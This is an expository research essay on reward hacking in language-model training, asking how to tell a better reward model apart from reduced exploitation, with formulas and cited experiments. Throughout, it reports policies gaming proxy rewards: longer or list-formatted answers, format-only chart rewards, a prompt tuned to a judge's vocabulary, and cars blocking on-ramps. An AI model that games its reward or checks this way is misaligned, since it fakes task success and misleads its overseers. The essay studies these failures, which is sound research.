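# Telling a reduction in reward hacking apart from a better reward model

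## The question and the terms it needs

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward through faults in the reward rather than through doing the intended task well. It arises in language models because nobody can grade every answer a model writes during training. Developers instead train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score highly. The reward model is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality developers want, such as a correct solution or the approval of a careful reader. Where the two disagree, training can raise the proxy while the true reward stays the same or falls.

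Developers can respond to reward hacking by making the reward model more accurate or by keeping the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Papers on either approach tend to report better answers, and that result alone could come from either one.

Suppose three teams start from the same policy and reward model, and each reports that readers prefer its new answers to the old ones in 60 percent of comparisons. The data team retrained its reward model on more human judgments. The early-stopping team kept its reward model and ended training sooner. The ensemble team trained five reward models and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores.

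The data team's rise shows that its new reward model is better to train against, at least under that team's settings, but it doesn't show that the model ranks ordinary answers any better. The extra judgments may have changed the model's scores mainly on a few unusual kinds of answer that the old policy had drifted towards, such as very long ones.

The early-stopping team did not change its scoring rule, so the rule itself cannot have become more accurate. The last stretch of training was most likely doing harm by exploiting the rule's errors. But long training can also do other damage, such as eroding skills that the reward does not cover, and the 60 percent figure does not separate the two. With less training, the policy also writes answers closer to those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model will probably be right about them more often, even though its parameters did not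 change.

Both readings are possible for the ensemble team. None of its five models needs to be better than the original, but taking the minimum of their scores is a new scoring rule that may rank answers better than any single model does. The rule may also leave the ranking of ordinary answers unchanged and mark down only the answers on which the five models disagree.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs of answers

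A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. It learns from pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check for newer information. The user preferred the second answer.

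The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs.

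The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its result, and raw scores have no natural zero. True reward and proxy reward must therefore be put on one scale before one is subtracted from the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) does this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score is zero.

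The pairs also don't record why a person chose one answer over the other. The answer about Ramaphosa was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a model fitted to many such pairs may come to reward length or caution for its own sake. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured an error of this sort in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their larger reward model agreed with human labelers on 66.5 percent of pairs of news summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on. This figure is the model's held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. The labelers agreed with one another on 66.9 percent. Yet when an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. A reward model can thus come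 close to human agreement on average and still have a bias that an optimizer can exploit.

### Training and selecting against the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward is

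R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy and β the price of drift. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start pays 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

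Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. For each prompt, it draws n answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The distribution of returned answers differs from that of ordinary ones by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.2 for n = 512. A larger n therefore means more optimization pressure, as do more training steps or a larger KL divergence in reinforcement learning. KL divergence is suitable only for comparisons within one method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

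Either method can use a score for the whole solution or for each step. An outcome reward model gives one number to a finished solution, or checks only its final answer. A process reward model scores each step. If two arithmetic slips in a solution cancel out, an outcome check passes the solution, but a good process model marks it down at the first slip. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that outcome checks give a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful deduction. This is an error if the true reward depends on sound reasoning, but not if developers want only correct final answers.

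### Exploitation and the usual curve

As a working definition, exploitation means gaining proxy reward through the proxy's errors rather than through better answers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear example in which a model was trained on questions about charts with a reward that checked only the format of its answers. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, while its accuracy grew 1.1-fold. With rewards that took the answer itself into account, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of reward.

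Exploitation tends to grow with optimization pressure. As pressure increases, proxy reward keeps rising, while true reward rises for a time, levels off and then falls. This last stage, in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises, is called overoptimization. Stiennon and colleagues measured this pattern by training policies with a range of β values and asking labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

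The same rise and fall appears when the true reward is a matter of fact, so a judge's taste cannot account for it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted correct answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent by n = 512. On a harder reasoning benchmark, it fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent.

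Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the decline by the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item. Similarly, the highest-scoring of many answers is likely to be one that the reward model overrates, and a larger pool contains more extreme overestimates. They also prove, for a broad family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, that true reward has at most one turning point as pressure grows. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

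In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning may have declined from the start of training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent. The test set had 84 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points. A brief rise in accuracy before step 15 would also have gone unseen.

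True reward can also stay flat while the proxy rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by using the judge's favoured vocabulary, but did not change how precisely the system identified defects. So a fall in true reward while the proxy rises is a useful warning of exploitation, but exploitation can occur without such a fall.

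### Two explanations, and two more

The competing accounts of a gain can now be put exactly.

- **Better reward model.** The new reward model ranks a fixed set of answers more nearly as the true reward does. The set has to be the same for the old and the new model, so that a change in the policy cannot alter the result.
- **Less exploitation.** The ranking of that fixed set is no better, but a smaller part of the policy's proxy gain comes from the proxy's errors.

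It is tempting to decide between them by looking at the proxy–gold gap, which is proxy reward minus measured true reward on a common scale. (The name comes from experiments in which a stronger "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward.) Measured from the starting policy, the quantities obey a simple identity:

gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward − growth of the gap

In an invented example, the original run gains 2.0 in proxy reward and 0.8 in true reward, so the gap between them grows by 1.2. The data team gains 2.0 and 1.1, so its gap grows by 0.9. The early-stopping team gains 1.6 and 1.1, so its gap grows by 0.5. The gap grows less for both teams than in the original run, although only the data team changed its reward model. Smaller growth in the gap could therefore come from either less reward hacking or a better reward model.

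Both explanations can also be true at once, and with more data they probably are. Gao and colleagues found that extra comparisons both raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) offer a reason in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their idealized setting, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. More data raises this maximum only when log M is the smaller term, and in that case more optimization doesn't raise it and risks overoptimization. By this rule, when data is the limit, a 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only about 40 percent.

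Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on M, though they selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy. The formula also implies that the best amount of optimization grows with the amount of data. A data team that adds data but keeps its old stopping point may therefore benefit in two ways, because the new model ranks answers better and the old stopping point is no longer beyond the peak.

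A gain may also have neither cause. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. For example, two reward models could rank every answer identically, but one scores the likely answers between 0.50 and 0.52 while the other spreads them from 0 to 1. After the same number of training steps, the second will usually have produced the better policy, even though it is no more accurate and exploitation has not fallen. Best-of-n would show no difference between them because it uses only the order of the scores.

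Some apparent gains come from how they are measured. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, differences in summary length explained about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave their 6.7-billion-parameter model over supervised training.

### What hangs on the answer

The cause of a gain affects whether it survives stronger optimization. If the early-stopping team trains for longer, it loses its gain. A more accurate reward model should move the peak higher or further out, though not necessarily by much. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy reward model that developers updated during training to match an expert model. Each update restored the match, but when the proxy had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, overoptimization returned within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that had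 also learned from the expert's written feedback withstood more optimization.

It also affects whether the gain carries over to another policy. The evidence only partly supports the expectation that a better reward model will help any policy, while a well-chosen stopping point will suit only the run it came from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers it picked out of 16. The relation did not hold in PPO training with 17 reward models. Models of middling and high accuracy gave similar results, and accurate models built on a different base from the policy's often failed to improve the policy. These runs all began from one policy, so they varied the reward model's base but not the policy's. Razin and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory,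 that the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

Finally, developers want to know whether a gain will add to other fixes. Two methods that remove the same errors should achieve little more together than either does alone. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the ensemble team's lowest-score rule and found that its benefit added to that of a larger reward model or more training data. In PPO, the rule alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance. The rule evidently did something that more data and a larger model had not, but additivity alone does not show whether that was better ranking or less exploitation.

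## What it means for a reward model to be more accurate

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs of answers in the test as much as on the model, so Razin and colleagues write the pairs into their definition. For a prompt x and a distribution D over pairs of answers,

accuracy on D = P[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as r\*(x, y) − r\*(x, y′) ], with (y, y′) drawn from D

where r is the reward model and r\* the true reward.

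Which of two reward models is more accurate can depend on D. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a strong public reward model in place of the true reward. One of the five, trained only on pairs written by the starting policy, correctly ranked 66.0 percent of that policy's pairs but only 63.0 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models. Another, trained only on UltraFeedback, correctly ranked 58.7 percent of the policy's pairs and 76.2 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback.

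### Four kinds of accuracy

Four choices of test answers matter for reward hacking.

- **Held-out accuracy** uses pairs that developers set aside from the reward model's training data, or pairs from a public benchmark. Other models have usually written the answers.
- **Accuracy on the starting policy's answers** uses pairs sampled before any optimization. Best-of-n chooses among such answers, and reinforcement learning begins with them.
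- **On-policy accuracy** uses pairs sampled from the current policy, so the test set changes as training proceeds.
- **Tail accuracy** is the true quality of the answers that the reward model ranks at the very top.

Tail accuracy can be terrible even when pairwise accuracy is nearly perfect. For example, a reward model might rank 1,000 answers to a prompt correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It would misorder only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so its pairwise accuracy would be 99.8 percent, but best-of-n with those 1,000 candidates would return the worst answer.

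*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the tail directly. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has about 2,500 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, all of which a program can check. A reward model picks one of K answers to each prompt, and the benchmark records how often the pick is correct as K grows from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as K grew.

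### When greater accuracy and less exploitation are the same change

When a reward model is judged on the optimized policy's answers, "more accurate" and "less exploitable" can describe the same fact about it. For example, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 8 percent of the answers in its dialogue data were lists, but that after reinforcement learning several policies wrote lists about half the time.

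Suppose a reward model always scores a list above a prose answer, although the list is better only half the time, and ranks 75 percent of all other pairs correctly. If 8 percent of answers are lists, about 15 percent of random pairs contain one list and one prose answer, and the model's overall accuracy is about 71 percent. If half the answers are lists, half the pairs contain one of each, and accuracy falls to 62.5 percent.

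Developers now remove the bias, and the model ranks 75 percent of the mixed pairs correctly as well. Its accuracy rises by less than 4 points on the original data and by 12.5 points on the optimized policy's answers. Exploitation also falls, because a policy trained against the repaired model has no reason to write a list where prose would be better. A researcher who tests on the original data will report a slightly better reward model and much less reward hacking, while one who tests on the old optimized policy's answers will report a much better reward model. The data team in the opening example could be in this position.

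Choosing between the two explanations therefore requires specifying a reference distribution, the fixed set of answers on which to compare the old and new reward models. On-policy accuracy can't replace this comparison because it can rise without any change to the reward model, as it probably did for the early-stopping team.

One practical approach is to save answers from the starting policy and the old optimized policy, and to test both reward models on each set. If the new model does better only on the optimized policy's answers, it probably no longer makes a particular exploitable error. If it does better on both sets, it ranks answers better in general.

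### Whether held-out accuracy determines robustness

Labels for the optimized policy's answers are expensive and don't exist until the policy has been trained. Developers would therefore like held-out accuracy to predict how reliable a reward model will remain when a policy is optimized against it.

In one idealized case it does. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Let d be the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from true reward:

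d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_z²)

where σ_r² is the variance of true reward and σ_z² the variance of the noise. An answer with proxy score s then has an expected true reward of d·s. So d is also the share of any gain in proxy reward that is real, however strong the optimization.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, computed the relation between d and accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form. Take two answers, and compare the difference in their true rewards with the difference in their scores. These differences are normal variables with correlation √d, so they have the same sign with probability

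accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

A reward model's accuracy completely determines the degree of exploitation. At 67 percent accuracy, a quarter of the proxy gain is real. At 75 percent, half of it is real, and at 90 percent, about nine tenths is.

Under these assumptions, however, true reward can never fall while proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues point out that true reward does start to fall in measured curves, so real reward models must have other errors too. They expect most of the decline to come from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and held-out pairs contain few such answers.

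Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. Validation loss is the training objective computed on held-out pairs. It is close to held-out accuracy, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. To test this, they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs and kept 10,000 for validation. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of the rest, ran best-of-1,000 against each proxy, and plotted the gold score of the chosen answers against validation loss.

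They called the result weak evidence for their hypothesis. The proxies all had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model, which may have made their errors unusually alike. Most plotted points were also averages over several random seeds, which would have hidden much of any difference in robustness between individual models with equal loss.

To study those individual differences, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, replies by an assistant, and the factual consistency of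 news summaries. On held-out data, the 25 models in each group were almost indistinguishable.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

*Mean held-out accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across 25 reward models (Eisenstein and colleagues).*

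Optimization made the reward models disagree more. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both Reddit summaries and assistant replies and at every model size. In reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt every 2,000 steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most sharply under a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

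Reward models can choose different summaries without any of the models being worse, since two summaries can be equally good. A reward model also tends to score its own top choices too high because of the winner's curse. Comparing the scores that other reward models give those choices is more informative. Models with a different pretraining seed scored them significantly lower than models with the same seed did, and the gap didn't close as the models grew. Reward models thus inherit some of their errors from pretraining, and fine-tuning on preference data doesn't remove them. If researchers use a second reward model built on the same base as a judge, it won't detect part of the exploitation.

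These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues. Validation loss may predict how well a training recipe does on average but provide little information about a particular reward model that the recipe produces.

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and outcome more directly. They fine-tuned ten reward models from one base on copies of a dataset in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. Each model in turn served as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which made 90 combinations. For each combination they measured the share of the attainable gain that the policy achieved:

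[J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)]

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimized the same way against the gold model.

The rank correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public benchmark, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy could give very different results. With one gold model, true reward hardly declined under strong best-of-n selection, but with another it declined for nearly every proxy. Accuracy did not fully predict the results even though the ten models shared a base and differed mainly in label noise, which should have kept their errors close to the idealized case above.

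### What else predicts the outcome

Wen and colleagues tried taking the test answers from the policy they were about to optimize, and found no consistent benefit. The correlation for best-of-n was 0.64, lower than with the benchmark's own answers, and for PPO it rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. These answers came from the policy before optimization, so the experiment doesn't show whether answers from the optimized policy would have predicted more.

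The quality of the test answers mattered more. As judged by the gold model, the most predictive pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder, which moves the policy into a region where the reward model must distinguish good answers from very good ones.

Frick and colleagues checked their predictors against human votes. They used nine well-regarded reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers and doesn't sample new ones during training. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

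Plain pairwise accuracy on human preference data had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories had a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, which would make sense if a policy finds and exploits the weakest area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Four of the nine trained policies scored a little below the untrained one, though within the margin of error.

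Nine reward models are too few to support strong conclusions. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is not meaningful by itself. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics, and the highest correlation among many will look stronger than it really is. Most importantly for reward hacking, DPO never lets the policy search for new high-scoring answers. Frick and colleagues note that measures of overoptimization may matter more for methods that allow this search.

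Malik and colleagues found similar PPO results for all well-matched reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on RewardBench 2. However, they reported only the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which leaves out any later decline, where a more robust reward model would show its advantage. The results show that moderate accuracy is enough to reach a good peak, but not that these reward models are equally hard to exploit.

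Later work has not found a dependable predictor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for reward models that must follow an individual user's preferences. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and results were better. RewardBench scores were a useful but unreliable guide to these outcomes, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more.

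### Teaching better without ranking better

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They saved reward models at many points in training and used each one to train small T5 policies to answer ambiguous factual questions. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. On all three criteria, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

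The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three other reward models served as judges, with accuracies of 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent, so they were barely better than the most accurate models under test. A policy may have scored lower only because it departed from the judges' errors. The reward models under test were also trained for different lengths of time, which changes the spread of their scores as well as their accuracy. For relevance and completeness, the scores from the reward model behind the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate one, but for factuality they varied less.

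The spread matters because, as noted earlier, reinforcement learning is slow when the likely answers get nearly equal scores. The reason lies in the gradient of the expected reward, which sets the direction and size of each update:

E[ (r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers. If every likely answer scores close to r̄, the first factor is close to zero and the policy hardly moves. The gradient can be no larger than the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square size of the second factor. Razin and colleagues prove that the policy doesn't soon escape from this flat region. The minimum time to raise true reward by a given amount grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer.

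Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Razin and colleagues normalized their reward models for this reason. The remaining differences in variance reflect how each model divides its range between answers the policy is likely to write and less likely ones.

They then compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order. The compressed model still ranked every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores on the policy's answers was only 0.111. True reward rose much more slowly with it than with the reward model trained on the policy's own pairs, which had an accuracy of 66.0 percent and a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect proxy also worked better than the original gold model, whose variance was 0.256.

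After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model with perfect accuracy and low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that the relation can change with the choice of reward models. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

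High variance doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise to match. The advantage of high variance is also mostly speed. With longer training, true reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Researchers therefore need the whole training curve to distinguish a reward model that speeds up training from one that is more accurate or less exploitable.

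### When measured accuracy falls because the policy improved

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that on-policy accuracy can fall when the policy gets better, even if the scoring model makes no mistakes. A fall is therefore not necessarily a sign that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model.

In some tasks, an answer succeeds only if it meets two conditions, F and M. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, F might be that the final answer is in a box, as the instructions require, and M that the number is right. A verifier (a model that checks answers) scores only F, but developers test it against overall success. They measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Scoring answers at random gives an expected AUC of 0.5.

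Let q be the share of failures that already satisfy F, and draw one success and one failure at random.

- With probability 1 − q, the failure violates F. This is the kind of failure that the verifier exists to catch. Call the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly A_own.
- With probability q, the failure satisfies F and violates only M. Call the probability of a correct ranking here A_cross.

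Adding the two cases gives

AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

A perfect verifier gives 1 to every answer that satisfies F and 0 to every other answer. It catches every violation of F, so A_own = 1. When the failure satisfies F, both answers score 1 and tie, so A_cross = 1/2. Therefore

AUC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns to satisfy F, fewer of its failures violate F, so q approaches 1 and the perfect verifier's AUC approaches 0.5, the same as random guessing. In the GSM8K experiment, training raised the share of boxed answers from 42 to 98 percent and the share of successful answers from 30 to 65 percent. q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the perfect verifier's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519. A learned verifier's AUC also fell, from 0.919 to 0.506, although its A_own barely changed (from 0.997 to 0.995). On an engine-design task, the perfect verifier's AUC fell from 0.833 to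 0.515.

The same test can rank a worse verifier above a better one. On the engine task, with q at 0.97, a learned verifier had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519, because its scores carried a little information about M. Its AUC was 0.532, higher than the perfect verifier's 0.515.

Developers who respond to the low figure by retraining the verifier may make it worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a task in which a policy designs software to process heart recordings within a device's memory and speed limits. They retrained a nearly perfect verifier of those limits on the optimized policy's answers, using overall success as the label. Its AUC at detecting violations of the limits, measured on the starting policy's answers, fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models. Correct labels for F didn't always prevent the loss, because the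 optimized policy rarely broke the limits and so supplied few examples of violations. Adding saved answers from the starting policy did prevent it. The experiment didn't use a large language model as a verifier, so the size of the loss may differ in practice.

The problem does not arise if developers have trustworthy labels for F and test the verifier against them, preferably on a fixed set of answers that still contains violations of F. It also does not arise in this form for a reward model meant to predict overall success, because F is then success itself, so no failure satisfies F and q is zero. A milder version remains because AUC averages over the kinds of failure present, weighted by how common each one is. If training removes the failures that are easiest to detect, an unchanged reward model's AUC falls.

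Cieślak and Łubiński also describe an optimizer that exploited their engine verifier. Its designs had a predicted feasibility of 0.9999, but only 1.8 percent of them were feasible. The AUC fell in that case too, so we can't tell exploitation from improvement by a fall in AUC alone.

A high AUC before training can mislead in the same way. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned model to score its attempts from camera images. The model separated the starting policy's successes from its failures with an AUC of 0.850, but most of those failures achieved little and were easy to score low. The AUC was only 0.539 between successes and attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Training on the model's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training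 on the simulator's own record of success also raised the success rate, but left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged. Computing a separate AUC for each kind of failure would have revealed the weakness before training.

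## What it means for a policy to exploit a reward model less

How much a policy exploits a reward model depends on the policy, the reward model and how strongly training optimizes the policy against it. A reward model can have a serious flaw that no policy ever exploits. Some definitions of reward hacking describe only the reward model and others describe what the policy does. Two papers with the same measurements can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a method reduced reward hacking.

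### Definitions of reward hacking

In the strictest definition, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if they put any two policies in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′), for some π and π′ in the set of policies under consideration

where J is a policy's average reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

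The robot has only eight possible plans, but a language model can give each answer with any probability. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or orders all policies exactly as the true reward does. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. For example, suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.5 in true reward and 0.6 on the proxy. A policy that gives the best answer 55 percent of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 0.55 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

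Unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding a condition that excludes some lists, including any list of two policies.

Nearly every learned reward model is therefore hackable before and after a repair, so this definition can't be used to detect an improvement. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, and point out that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. They suggest ignoring small disagreements, or weighting each disagreement by the chance that it will come up during training.

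Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason designers choose a proxy, which is that it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the starting policy had:

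J_true(π) < J_true(π₀)

In one test, a few automated cars drove among simulated human drivers. The proxy reward was average speed, and the true reward was short commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In a test with a language model, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, unrestrained training lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

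*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues as the less strict of the two. That definition also allows the proxy to be wrong about anything the starting policy never does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) work out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation, and find that it can be arbitrarily low for behaviour the starting policy never shows. A high correlation on ordinary answers therefore guarantees no more than high held-out accuracy does.

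Most experiments on language models use a simpler test, which is whether the gold score falls while the proxy score rises. This test and the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues disagree about a common case. Suppose a policy's true reward starts at 0, climbs to 1.25 and then drops to 0.8, while its proxy reward rises throughout. The drop after the peak counts as reward hacking under the simpler test, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because 0.8 is still above 0. A new method that kept the true reward at 1.25 would therefore reduce reward hacking under the simpler test but make no difference under their definition.

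The verdict also depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference were the policy at the peak, the later decline would count as hacking. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticize the definition for leaving this choice open. They add that, with a single threshold, a policy just below it counts the same as a disastrous one.

### A gap does not require an exploit

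Other papers look at the gap between proxy and true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of any situation and action for which the proxy is far above the true reward. By this definition, a proxy that added five points to every answer's true reward would be hacked. Wahi notes that a constant error like this doesn't change how answers are ranked, so the proxy would still rank every answer correctly. Subtracting the starting policy's gap removes the constant error, but the gap can still grow during optimization without an exploit.

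In the idealized case from the discussion of accuracy, the proxy is true reward plus independent normal noise. If the true reward and the noise have the same variance, half of any proxy gain is real, so a proxy gain of 2 predicts a true gain of 1. The gap between proxy and true reward grows by 1, yet the reward model doesn't systematically overrate any phrase or format that a policy could learn to use, and more optimization always brings better answers. Half of the proxy gain comes from the proxy's errors, so it counts as exploitation in the broad sense, but the only remedy is a reward model that is more accurate in general.

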